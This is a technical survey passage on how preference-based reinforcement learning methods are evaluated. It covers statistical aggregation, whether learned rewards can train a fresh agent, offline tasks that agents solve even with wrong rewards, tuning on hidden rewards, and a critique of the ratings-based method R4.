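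To combine the runs, Lee and colleagues use the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. With ten runs, the usual code drops two at each end. If a method scores 0.9 in eight runs and 0.1 in two, its mean is 0.74 and its interquartile mean is 0.90. A second method that scores 0.8 every time gets 0.80 on both, so it ranks higher by the mean but lower by the interquartile mean. Ignoring the two bad runs makes sense if they were freak events, but not if the method fails one time in five, because a user who trains only one agent would then have a one-in-five chance of a failure. Lee and colleagues also plot the mean and the median in their appendix, where such failures would show up as a gap between the two.

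The 95% confidence intervals come from bootstrapping, which draws ten runs at random from the ten available, allowing repeats, and recomputes the average. After many such draws, the middle 95% of these averages form the interval.

An interval can only reflect failures that occurred in the sample, which is a good reason to use ten or more seeds. If a method fails in 10% of runs, a sample of five runs will contain no failures 59% of the time, a sample of ten 35% of the time and a sample of twenty 12% of the time. Detecting small differences between methods takes far more runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.15, the difference between two methods' mean scores has a standard error of 0.095 with five runs each and 0.067 with ten. For a difference of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, each method needs 72 runs.

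The reported spread also has to measure variation between runs, because a reader cannot judge from variation during training whether another seed would give the same result. For simulated labels on Walker-walk, Metcalf and colleagues report a spread of 0.28 for the score up to step 190,000, 0.03 for the later score and 0.25 for the overall score. These cannot all be standard deviations between runs. A run's overall score is 38% its early score and 62% its later one, so the overall standard deviation could be at most $0.38 \times 0.28 + 0.62 \times 0.03 \approx 0.125$. If the numbers instead describe how much the score varied during training, the overall figure should be 0.25, as printed, and the same calculation fits the other tasks to within 0.01.

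*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* describes its spreads as standard deviations over ten seeds. But it uses the same score, and if its spreads were also computed over training, the standard error of 0.07 calculated earlier for comparing PEBBLE's 0.85 with 0.90 would be invalid.

Averages over tasks can hide just as much. The same paper gives PEBBLE and RUNE an average of 0.46 each over ten combinations of task and budget. The tie depends on one combination, Quadruped-walk with 500 labels, where RUNE scores 1.10 and PEBBLE 0.56. Without it, PEBBLE averages 0.44 and RUNE 0.39. One of the paper's own variants collapsed on both arm tasks, which make up four of the ten combinations. Its average of 0.47 evidently counts those four as zero. This is fair, because averaging only the other six would give 0.80 and make an unreliable method look like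 the best in the table.

### Training a fresh agent on the finished reward

All these scores measure the agent that trained while the reward was being learned, so they don't show whether the finished reward could train another agent. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this by freezing the learned reward, training a new agent on it from random weights, and scoring that agent on the ground-truth reward.

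Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running body, with SAC and 2,000 comparisons from a random teacher. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of questions, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five fresh agents on each reward. More training raised the original agent's return but lowered the fresh agents' return. An experimenter who looked only at the usual score, the original agent's return, would therefore have picked the setting with the least reusable rewards.

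McKinney and colleagues suggest that the labelled data is the cause. In an example run of 8 million steps, nearly all the labelled segments showed good running, whereas those from a run of 1 million steps covered the whole range of performance. A reward network trained mostly on good running may be inaccurate for a new agent's early flailing. The original agent is largely protected from such errors. It began training with earlier versions of the reward, and when it moved into new behaviour, the teacher labelled some of it and the next refit could correct the reward there. By the end, the reward only has to be accurate for what this agent now does.

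A second experiment shows that the usual score can also miss the effect of a design choice. In a 20-by-20 grid, the agent earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms, and the original agents rarely visited the outer one. The original agents' returns hardly differed between a single reward network and the average of five. With a single network, however, some fresh agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the average of five, every fresh agent did at least as well as its original. A single network sometimes gave very high rewards to places the labels did not cover, and averaging reduced these errors.

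The evidence for the effect of longer training is narrower. The effect did not appear in a simpler grid task, and HalfCheetah's reward is nearly linear in what the agent observes. The HalfCheetah rewards came from single networks, whereas B-Pref averages three. McKinney and colleagues also left out PEBBLE's exploration phase, which gives the teacher more varied behaviour to label at the start and might have made the rewards more reusable.

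A later test, in an appendix to *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, found milder results. It trained fresh SAC agents on frozen rewards from PEBBLE and from the paper's own method. On Walker-walk, the fresh agents usually did slightly worse than the originals. On Quadruped-walk, with more than 200 labels, fresh agents trained on the paper's own rewards did better than the originals and learned faster than SAC did on the ground-truth reward. Results with plain PEBBLE rewards were mixed. The paper did not vary the amount of training between rounds of questions, so it doesn't test whether the trend on HalfCheetah holds elsewhere.

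In the offline setting, two-stage methods always train a new agent on a finished reward, so their ordinary scores already include part of this test. But offline algorithms keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour, which is also where the labelled segments come from, so large errors in the reward elsewhere may go undetected. In the online setting, the test needs no new labels, only another training run for each learned reward. A failed test may not matter to someone who only wants a policy for the training environment, as McKinney and colleagues acknowledge, but it does matter to someone who plans to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm or a different agent.

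## Tasks that can be solved without the right reward

A high score shows that a method learned the teacher's preferences only if an agent that learned nothing about them would score low. On several popular tasks, such an agent can score well because the environment or the dataset reveals what the teacher wants.

### Episodes that end early

The simplest leak is an episode that stops when something goes wrong. A common example is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the hopper's ground-truth reward as one point for each step it stays up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort.

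Suppose a reward network has learned nothing from the labels and returns 0.5 for every step. An agent that falls after 200 steps collects 100 learned points, while one that stays up for the full 1,000 steps collects 500, so training teaches the agent to stay up. If it stands still, it earns about 1,000 ground-truth points, compared with about 3,000 for an agent that hops forward at a speed of 2. Its normalised return is therefore 0.33, even though the labels contributed nothing. A reward of −0.5 for every step would have fitted the labels equally well but taught the agent to fall immediately.

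Christiano and colleagues noticed that such episode endings carry information about the task even when the agent can't see the reward, so they removed them. On the robot tasks, they replaced ending the episode after a fall with a penalty, which the agent had to learn from the labels like the rest of the reward. On Atari, they hid lost lives and game endings from the agent, so that play looked like one continuous episode.

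The documentation for *imitation*, an open-source library of reward learning and imitation learning algorithms, warns about the same problem. Its examples include CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, and MountainCar, where it drives a car out of a valley. An agent can solve either task even if only the sign of the reward is right. A positive reward leads it to keep the pole up as long as possible, and a negative reward leads it to leave the valley quickly. An algorithm that happens to favour positive rewards will therefore look good on CartPole and bad on MountainCar. The documentation recommends episodes of fixed length, and by default the library raises an error when lengths vary.

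B-Pref's fixed-length episodes avoid this leak.

### Good agents from wrong rewards

The offline setting has a second leak, which remains even when the learner never sees an episode end. Li and colleagues found it by training agents on deliberately wrong rewards. They took recorded behaviour from D4RL, a popular offline benchmark, and replaced every step's reward with either zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1.

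The experiments used three simulated bodies (hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah), with five datasets for each. The "random" data come from an untrained agent, the "medium" data from a partly trained one and the "expert" data from a fully trained one. "Medium-expert" combines the medium and expert data, and "medium-replay" contains everything an agent did while training to medium level. The experiments also included 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. They compared five algorithms: ATAC and PSPI, which have proven guarantees of caution; IQL (Implicit Q-Learning) and CQL, which practitioners use widely; and Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from past behaviour and a target return. The total was about 16,000 trained agents, including those for tuning and a separate safety experiment. Each final score is an average over ten random seeds.

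The table shows some of ATAC's normalised D4RL scores, where 100 is roughly expert level. The last column is explained below.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated | Estimated data bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 | 11.8 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 | 1.9 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 | 3.7 |
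| Walker2d, expert | 107 | 110 | 108 | 107 | 108 | infinite |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 41 | 51 | 43 | 43 | 41 | 1.7 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 | 1.7 |

On hopper-medium, ATAC scored higher with each of the three wrong rewards than with the true one. With the wrong rewards, it also scored far above the recorded behaviour and above the 53 reached by behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions without using any reward. The recorded hopper stayed up for 457 steps on average, while ATAC's wrong-reward agents stayed up for at least 997 of 1,000, although none of these rewards encouraged this.

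### Why staying within the data is enough

Offline algorithms share a precaution called *pessimism*. A dataset contains no evidence about what follows from actions that nobody recorded, so the algorithm assumes that they turn out badly. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a problem with a constraint that nobody wrote into it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le 0.$$

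Here $\tilde r$ is whatever reward the agent trains on, and $c$ is 1 for a state-action pair outside the data and 0 otherwise. Since $c$ is never negative, the constraint requires the agent never to leave the data. The paper calls the tendency to stay within the data the *survival instinct*.

For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the algorithm subtracts one point for every step outside the data. A hopper that stays up remains within the data forever. A hopper that falls at step 50 reaches a point where the recordings stop, and from there it loses one point per step, or about 60 points after discounting. With a reward of zero, staying up is worth 0 and falling is worth about −60. If the negated reward makes every step of hopping worth −0.5, staying up is worth −50 and falling about −80, so the agent still stays up.

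The result depends on how the algorithm treats falls. If it treated a fall as the true end of an episode, with no penalties afterwards, the agent would lose only 20 points by falling, and an agent trained on the negated reward would fall. Li and colleagues therefore deleted the final transition of every fall from the hopper and walker2d data before training on wrong rewards.

Pessimism keeps the agent within the data, but this produces good behaviour only if staying within the data requires it. In most of the hopper and walker2d datasets, longer episodes have higher returns, because episodes end early only when something goes wrong. A policy that stays within such data for long has to behave fairly well. Expert data have the same effect because a policy can remain among an expert's states and actions only by acting like the expert. Behaviour cloning doesn't get the full benefit because it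 also copies the recorded actions that lead to a fall 20 steps later, whereas an algorithm that plans ahead avoids them.

Formally, offline learning gives a near-optimal policy if either the reward is right or the data are biased in favour of good behaviour. This result assumes that the data cover everything the best policy does, and it does not account for the practical difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data. In the safety experiment, Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe transition from 16 datasets and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on 9 of the 16, so training does not always produce the survival instinct.

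### Where wrong rewards fail

A halfcheetah episode always lasts 1,000 steps, so its length cannot favour good behaviour. With wrong rewards on the medium data, ATAC scored 41 to 43, about the same as behaviour cloning. The medium-expert data contain both mediocre and excellent running, and an agent can stay within the data by doing either, so the reward matters a great deal. Wrong rewards reduced ATAC's score on these data from 92 to between 41 and 46. The medium-replay data for the hopper are similarly diverse, and wrong rewards lowered ATAC's score by 24 to 53 points.

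Whether a task can be solved without the right reward also depends on the algorithm. On walker2d-medium, CQL scored 81 with the true reward and between 1 and 15 with the wrong ones, while Decision Transformer scored about 76 with all four rewards.

IQL is the most relevant of the five because it is the usual choice in offline preference work. On hopper-medium-replay, it scored 61 with the true reward and 17, 2 and 4 with the zero, random and negated rewards. Deleting the falls from the data can explain this drop by itself, since IQL scored just 6 when Li and colleagues deleted them but kept the true reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show how IQL would do with an uninformative reward on the unaltered data, where falls still end the episode. It might do better than these figures suggest, because any reward that is positive on average would encourage the agent to stay up.

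The same check shows that much of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards on hopper-random came from deleting the falls from the data. ATAC scored 6 with the true reward and 18 to 31 with the wrong ones, but it scored 19 with the true reward once the falls were deleted.

The wrong-reward agents also got some indirect help from the true reward. Li and colleagues tuned the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, and picked the setting with the highest true score. On D4RL, they based each choice on only two seeds, which made it unreliable. For example, PSPI with random rewards on hopper-medium-expert averaged 101 in the tuning runs but 59 over ten new seeds. This help does not make the comparison with preference methods unfair if their settings were also chosen by true return, but a user without the true reward could not count on getting such scores.

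### Estimating the bias of a dataset

Li and colleagues propose measuring a dataset's bias by training one agent on each wrong reward and taking the worst of the three true returns:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\, 0\}}.$$

$J^*$ is an estimate of the best achievable return. If $J^*$ is 100 and the worst wrong-reward return is 75, the formula gives an estimate of $100/25 = 4$. The estimate is 1 if the worst wrong-reward return is 0, and infinite if that return equals or exceeds $J^*$. The last column of the table above applies the formula with $J^* = 100$.

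A dataset can have a low estimate and still be a poor test of learned rewards. The estimate for halfcheetah-medium is only 1.7, because its wrong-reward agents score far below an expert. But ATAC reached only 51 there with the true reward, against 41 to 43 with the wrong ones. That leaves a preference method about ten points in which to show that it learned anything, since an agent with a useless reward already gets over 80% of the true-reward score. Setting $J^*$ to the 51 that ATAC achieved raises the estimate to about 5.

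The formula can also miss a leak because it uses the worst of the three rewards, which is often the negated one. A preference method that fails is more likely to produce an uninformative reward than a negated one, so the zero and random rewards seem to be better comparisons for this purpose.

### Datasets built to need a reward

Shin and colleagues had already raised the problem for offline preference learning. According to Li and colleagues, Shin's team found that the offline algorithm AWR could learn well from zero or random rewards on D4RL's locomotion data. Shin's team suspected that AWR simply imitated the expert on expert data, but did not explain why it succeeded on other data.

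Choi and colleagues report that most offline preference papers up to 2024 used D4RL, and they built new datasets to replace it. They note that Shin and colleagues had also created datasets with this problem in mind, but tested them with 100 labels or fewer.

Most of their experiments use replay data from eight Meta-World tasks. For each task, they trained SAC on the ground-truth reward with three seeds, recorded everything the agents did, and stopped when the success rate was near 50% (in practice between 32% and 78%). The data therefore include early failures and later successes, so an agent can stay close to the data without completing the task. They then ran IQL with the same three wrong rewards as Li and colleagues to confirm that each dataset requires a good reward.

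The table shows average percentage success rates over the eight tasks. The plain reward network uses an exponential score function and no ranked lists. Inverse Preference Learning and DPPO (Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization) both train a policy without a reward network.

| Training signal | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| True reward (no labels) | 86 | 86 |
| LiRE | 75 | 83 |
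| SeqRank | 50 | 54 |
| OPRL | 43 | 43 |
| Preference Transformer | 41 | 39 |
| Plain reward network | 40 | 44 |
| Inverse Preference Learning | 24 | 30 |
| DPPO | 15 | 16 |
| Zero reward (no labels) | 10 | 10 |
| Random reward (no labels) | 9 | 9 |
| Negated reward (no labels) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that existing offline methods rarely beat the plain reward network on these data. On average, OPRL and Preference Transformer do about as well as the plain network, while DPPO and Inverse Preference Learning do much worse. But results vary by task. With 500 labels, Preference Transformer beat the plain network by 82% to 51% on lever-pull and lost by 43% to 80% on sweep.

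LiRE averaged 66% with 200 labels, while the plain network averaged 44% with 1,000. On a button task with a wall in the way, LiRE succeeded 79% of the time with 500 labels, compared with 56% for IQL with the true reward. However, LiRE's lead over the other methods depends on the tie threshold and on how long the reward network trains, as described earlier.

The controls also make the scores on single tasks easier to interpret. On sweep-into, the plain network with 500 labels succeeded 25% of the time, the same rate as IQL with a reward of zero, so there is no sign that the labels helped. Nor is there any for Preference Transformer (21%) or OPRL (26%). On both button tasks, the plain network also did no better than the zero reward.

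One way to use the controls is to put the wrong-reward score at 0 and the true-reward score at 1:

$$\frac{J_{\text{method}} - J_{\text{wrong}}}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

With the zero reward as the control on sweep-into, the plain network scores 0.00 and LiRE 0.45. Dividing by the true-reward score alone would give 0.31 and 0.62. The correction also matters on walking tasks. On a simulated humanoid from the DeepMind Control Suite, LiRE earned 104 points, IQL with the true reward 251 and IQL with a random reward 65. Dividing LiRE's score by the true-reward score gives 0.41, but subtracting the random-reward score from both first gives only 0.21. Since every two-stage method in the comparison used IQL, one set of controls works for all of them. DPPO and Inverse Preference Learning train their policies differently and would need their own controls.

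Choi and colleagues built a second kind of dataset from scripted policies for three robot-arm tasks, and LiRE did not win on all three. With 500 labels, DPPO succeeded at closing a box 41% of the time and LiRE 25%.

### The same tasks with different data

The leak also appeared in Meta-World when Li and colleagues tested it, so switching from D4RL to Meta-World isn't what removed it. For each of their 15 tasks, they recorded 10 attempts by a scripted expert and 100 by the same script with random noise added to its actions. They also changed the environment so that an episode ended on success, with a marker that the learner treats as staying at the goal forever. Failed attempts stopped after 500 steps, so the learner could stay within the data indefinitely only by succeeding.

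On Li and colleagues' reaching task, ATAC succeeded 81% to 83% of the time with wrong rewards and 86% with the true one, while behaviour cloning succeeded 59% of the time. They note that data from the unmodified environment would not generally have this bias, since successes and failures would all last 500 steps.

The two papers can be roughly compared because they share some tasks and an algorithm. On box-close with Li and colleagues' data, IQL succeeded 58% of the time with the true reward and 54% with a reward of zero. On Choi and colleagues' replay data for the same task, the figures were 93% and 0.5%. The papers also differ in how they scaled the true reward and whether the test goals were new, among other things, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two zero-reward results.

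Data from scripted experts doesn't always let an agent solve a task without the right reward. Choi and colleagues' scripted datasets contain 600 attempts per task, of which 100 come from an expert at that task. The other 500 come from experts at different tasks, random policies, and policies that act at random half the time. Trained on these data, IQL succeeded on box-close 4% of the time with a reward of zero and 65% of the time with the true reward. A paper that reports results "on Meta-World" therefore has to describe how its data were generated so that readers can judge how much the learned reward mattered.

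### Controls in later work

Wrong-reward controls are particularly useful for testing claims that a method is robust to label errors. Wrong labels have no effect on an agent that ignores its reward. If a dataset allows high scores with any reward, a method's stable performance under label noise may be due to the data alone.

In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) test SARA, a method that learns a summary of all the preferred segments and rewards behaviour for resembling it. With human labels on offline control benchmarks, SARA's returns stayed consistent as the rate of added label errors rose from 0% to 20%, while rival methods lost up to 73% of their returns on particular datasets. Returns alone cannot show whether SARA's reward was still informative or whether the agents hardly needed it.

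Rajaram and colleagues also measured how well the learned rewards correlate with the ground-truth rewards, and found higher correlations for SARA than for the competing methods at every error rate. The survival instinct can't inflate this measure, because it doesn't depend on training an agent. But a correlation doesn't show how much the reward helps an agent, so it can supplement a wrong-reward control but not replace it.

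Shuffling the labels among the pairs, while changing nothing else, would be an even better control for preference learning. The reward network would then learn nothing useful about the task, but its outputs would pass through the same bounds and normalisation as in the real experiment, and the agent would train on the same data with the same episode endings. Any score the agent reached would therefore be due to something other than the preferences.

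It is unclear how many papers from 2025 and 2026 run a control of either kind, or how many still rely on the affected D4RL datasets. Rajaram and colleagues credit Kim and colleagues' preference labels for D4RL tasks with making it possible to develop and compare algorithms. This suggests that the benchmark was still a reference point in 2025, but one paper is not enough to show what the field as a whole does.

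## Tuning, feedback budgets and unequal baselines

Results tables usually list the methods, the tasks, the teacher and the number of labels. Each method has many other settings, such as its learning rate, the time between rounds of questions and the rule for choosing pairs. These can affect its score as much as the idea the paper is testing. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tuned all settings of both algorithms separately for each environment. The table shows some of the values.

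| Setting | PEBBLE | PrefPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate on Walker | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Learning rate on Quadruped | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Learning rate on the arm tasks | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Exploration phase | 10,000 steps | 32,000 steps |
| Steps between feedback sessions on Walker | 20,000 | 32,000 |
| Steps between feedback sessions on Quadruped | 30,000 | 32,000 |
| Steps between feedback sessions on the arm tasks | 5,000 | chosen from 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 |
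| Comparisons per session on the arm tasks | 50 or 100 | chosen from 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 |

Because of these settings, the two algorithms spread the same feedback budget over different lengths of training. With 1,000 comparisons on Walker, both collect 100 in each of ten sessions, but the sessions span 180,000 training steps for PEBBLE and 288,000 for PrefPPO. PrefPPO's last comparisons can therefore cover more advanced behaviour, but they leave less time to train on the final learned reward in a run of the same length.

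On the walking tasks, PEBBLE collects feedback in ten sessions whether the budget is 500, 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons, so experiments that vary the budget also vary the number of comparisons per session. On the arm tasks, it uses 200 sessions spread over about a million steps.

Neither of B-Pref's settings tables lists how many updates the reward network gets after each feedback session. Choi and colleagues trained their reward networks for longer and found that the number of updates can matter a great deal.

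### Tuning on the hidden reward

Tuning requires a score to optimise. Lee and colleagues don't state which one they used, but it was presumably the ground-truth return or the success rate, since they report their results in these measures. Someone using preference-based learning in practice has neither. Tuning therefore gives a method information about the ground-truth reward that the feedback budget doesn't count.

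Tuning with human labels can take far more labels than the reported budget. For PrefPPO on the arm tasks, four intervals and five session sizes make 20 combinations, before any other setting varies. If each combination used 10,000 labels, trying all of them once would take 200,000 labels, or about 222 hours of a person's time at four seconds per label, but the paper would still report a budget of 10,000.

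Most of this feedback goes to runs that the experimenter discards. A person could pick the best of 20 finished agents with only 19 comparisons in a knockout tournament, if the answers were reliable. But in online training, each combination of hyperparameters produces different behaviour, so each needs its own labels during training. Offline trials can all use the same labels, so tuning requires far fewer, though someone still has to judge the resulting agents.

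Held-out labels can help choose some of the reward network's settings, but they don't show whether the agent's learning rate is right or whether the agent will exploit errors in the learned reward.

If tuning helps both methods in a comparison equally, it raises both scores without changing their order. The order can change if one method needs different settings for each task while the other works well with the same settings on all of them.

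### Measuring how much a method depends on tuning

Adkins and colleagues propose a measure that separates these two cases. They first put the scores from different environments on a common scale. Let $p(e,h)$ be a method's average return during learning in environment $e$ with setting $h$, where a "setting" means a full combination of values. If $p_5(e)$ and $p_{95}(e)$ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all the results in that environment, the normalised score is

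$$\Gamma(e,h) = \frac{p(e,h) - p_5(e)}{p_{95}(e) - p_5(e)}.$$

The sensitivity of the method over a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ is then

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \Gamma(e,h).$$

The part before the minus sign is the average score when the experimenter picks the best setting for each environment. The part after it is the average score with the best single setting for all environments. Suppose two methods, X and Y, have three possible settings and get these normalised scores on two tasks:

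| Setting | X on Walker | X on Button Press | Y on Walker | Y on Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With a separate setting for each task, X averages 0.90 and Y averages 0.80. With one setting for both tasks, X does best with C and averages 0.70, while Y does best with A and averages 0.775. The sensitivities are 0.20 for X and 0.025 for Y. A paper that tunes for each task, as B-Pref does, would report that X is better, but a user who has to keep one setting would do better with Y.

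A user with a new task would probably do slightly worse than the single-setting score, because the experimenter picks that setting using the true returns on all the tasks, including the one being scored.

In the PPO experiments described earlier, some forms of normalisation raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity, $\Phi$. The single-setting score equals the tuned score minus $\Phi$, so it rises only when the tuned score increases by more than $\Phi$ does. This happened when PPO standardised its *advantages* (estimates of how much better an action is than usual) within each small batch of data. With two forms of scaling based on percentiles of the return, $\Phi$ increased by more than the tuned score. These help an experimenter who can tune for every task, but a user with one fixed setting does worse with them than with plain PPO.

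Two methods with the same sensitivity can still differ in how much work they take to tune. Adkins and colleagues therefore also count how many settings must be tuned separately for each environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. They varied four settings of PPO, and for some variants the score stopped improving after three settings had been tuned.

Both measures depend on the choice of environments and on the grid of values. Adding easy tasks, on which every setting works, makes a method look less sensitive. The experiments also do not directly test preference learning, because the agents trained on ground-truth rewards in five simulated bodies. For a preference method, the grid would have to include the settings for feedback and for the reward network, and testing each point on it would require labels.

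### Choosing the questions

Lee and colleagues tested several rules for choosing pairs with PEBBLE on Quadruped, using 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons and ten runs per setting. Apart from plain random selection, every rule starts with a random pool of candidate pairs and keeps some of them:

- Disagreement keeps pairs on which several reward networks give the most varied preference probabilities.
- Entropy keeps pairs for which a single network's probability is closest to 50%.
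- Coverage keeps pairs that together represent the variety of the pool.
- Hybrid rules first shortlist pairs by disagreement or entropy and then apply coverage.

Disagreement and entropy can select different pairs. If three networks estimate the probability that $A$ is better as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, they disagree strongly, and a label will show that at least one of them is wrong. If all three estimate 0.5, disagreement is zero, although each network is maximally uncertain. The entropy rule would select this second pair, which may be a tie.

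The rules based on uncertainty (disagreement and entropy) gave the higher returns. Coverage did no better than random selection and took longer to compute. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward network learns more from uncertain pairs, but the experiment covers only one algorithm on one task.

The poor result for coverage may also depend on units. The rule joins the states of both segments into one vector and measures the Euclidean distance between vectors. If an angle varies by 1 and a speed by 10, the speed can contribute 100 times as much to the squared distance. Rescaling the inputs could therefore change which pairs the rule picks. Lee and colleagues also note that the distance depends on the order of the two segments in a pair, though they expect this to matter little.

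B-Pref uses the same disagreement rule to choose questions for PEBBLE and PrefPPO, so the choice of questions is not an obvious source of unfairness between them. It can make a comparison unfair when a new method uses its own rule and the baseline keeps an older one. The experimenter then has to run the new method with the old rule, or the baseline with the new one, to find out where the gain comes from.

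### When to ask

Lee and colleagues also tested PEBBLE with the Oracle teacher under three feedback schedules, each with the same total number of comparisons. The uniform schedule spreads them evenly across sessions, the decreasing schedule puts more at the start, and the increasing schedule puts more towards the end. The opening session is twice as large in the decreasing schedule as in the uniform one, and half as large in the increasing one. With 2,000 comparisons in ten sessions, the opening session would have 200 under the uniform schedule, 400 under the decreasing one and 100 under the increasing one.

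Neither of the changing schedules brought a large gain in most environments. This is evidence that PEBBLE's results don't depend much on its uniform schedule, but the comparison covers only moderate changes to the schedule and a teacher that makes no mistakes.

Repeating the test requires more than the printed formula, which makes the number of questions per session in the decreasing schedule roughly proportional to $T/(t+T)$, where $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the episode length. With 1,000-step episodes and sessions 20,000 steps apart, the first session would get 45% of all questions if it came at step 10,000, and even more if it came earlier. Doubling the uniform session size gives only 20%, so the experiments probably used a different formula or a different $T$.

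### Ratings and comparisons

Feedback budgets usually count answers, but answers can differ greatly in how much effort they take and how much information they give. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* proposes R4, which learns from ratings. The teacher rates one segment at a time by assigning it to a class, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". R4 then trains the reward network to put segments from different classes in the right order.

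The paper gives R4 and three comparison methods (PEBBLE, SURF and QPA) the same number of answers. It points out that a person would have to assess twice as many segments for the comparison methods, because each of their questions shows two segments and each of R4's shows one. If the budget counted segments instead, PEBBLE would get only 250 comparisons for every 500 ratings given to R4, so counting answers favours the comparison methods in this respect.

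They are less generous in terms of information. Suppose a teacher rates 100 segments and puts ten into each of ten classes. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 450 contain two segments from the same class, so the ratings order the other 4,500, while 100 comparisons explicitly order at most 100. Many of the 4,500 orderings follow from others, but the ratings still give much more information about how the segments are spread out, whereas comparing two bad segments doesn't show that both are bad.

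How informative a rating is depends on the classes, which the experimenter defines by ground-truth return. On Walker-walk, R4's simulated rater starts with 16 classes, with the lowest boundaries at 10, 20 and 30 points on a scale that runs to 1,000. After the first 40 ratings, it merges the low classes and continues with ten. On Humanoid-stand, the lowest boundary is at 0.01. A person might struggle to distinguish bad attempts this finely, and choosing the boundaries requires knowing the hidden reward's scale.

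Even among comparison methods, the same number of answers can require viewing different numbers of distinct segments. LiRE's ranked lists contain about 47 segments per 100 questions because it reuses segments, whereas 100 independent pairs contain up to 200. The reuse saves people time only if they remember the segments. Labelling time would be a better measure of human effort, but measuring it requires experiments with people.

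### Is R4 ahead because of its method?

The table shows the average final returns from the online experiments, with five runs per method. RbRL is an earlier method that also learns from ratings.

| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker-stand | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah-run | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
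| Quadruped-walk | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped-run | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid-stand | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

On the two Quadruped tasks, both rating methods did much better than all three comparison methods, and RbRL was about as good as R4 at running. This suggests that the type of feedback matters more there than R4's way of using it. RbRL did poorly on the other tasks, so ratings alone cannot explain R4's lead there.

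R4 also has its own feedback schedule, with more frequent feedback early in training, and its own rule for choosing segments. The baselines kept their uniform schedules and default selection rules. The paper tested R4's schedule on the baselines and reports in the main text that it degraded their performance, but the appendix says that their performance stayed similar or degraded. Giving each method the schedule that suits it better is reasonable, and an ablation suggests that R4 doesn't depend much on its schedule or selection rule, since it did about as well in two of three tasks when both were removed.

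R4 also uses smaller reward networks, with a single hidden layer of 100 units, compared with three layers of 256 units each for PEBBLE in B-Pref. Its training adds a penalty on large learned rewards. These choices may help when labels are scarce, and the main comparison can't separate their effect from that of R4's loss function.

Labels may have been very scarce in this experiment. PEBBLE's final return on Walker-walk was 246, which is low for a method that usually does well there with 1,000 labels. The paper's text gives the number of labels per session (20 on Humanoid-stand and 10 elsewhere) but not the total. If the total was far below the 500 to 2,000 labels for which B-Pref tuned PEBBLE on the walking tasks, PEBBLE's default settings may have been a poor fit.

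The learned rewards also raise doubts about the cause of R4's lead on Cheetah-run. The paper measured how similarly the learned and ground-truth rewards rank the behaviour seen in training, on a scale from −1 to 1. PEBBLE scored 0.88 and R4 only 0.60, although R4's agent earned far more reward. The behaviour seen in training probably differed between the two methods, which makes the scores hard to compare, but they suggest that something other than a more accurate ranking helped R4.

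The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. On Walker-walk, the paper reports $p = 0.005$ for the difference in final return between R4 and QPA (737 and 627, with standard deviations of 173 and 199). A test on five runs per method would give about $p = 0.4$. The published value is consistent with 50 observations per method, which suggests that the test treated several evaluations of each run as independent. The tests on the whole learning curve, however, are consistent with five observations. The paper claims that R4 learned significantly faster than every baseline on three tasks, but at its own threshold of 0.0125, its tables support this only for Humanoid-stand.

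R4's advantage with these implementations seems real on Humanoid-stand and plausible on several other tasks. The experiment is not good evidence that ratings are generally better than comparisons, or that the gap would remain if someone tuned the baselines for the same budget.

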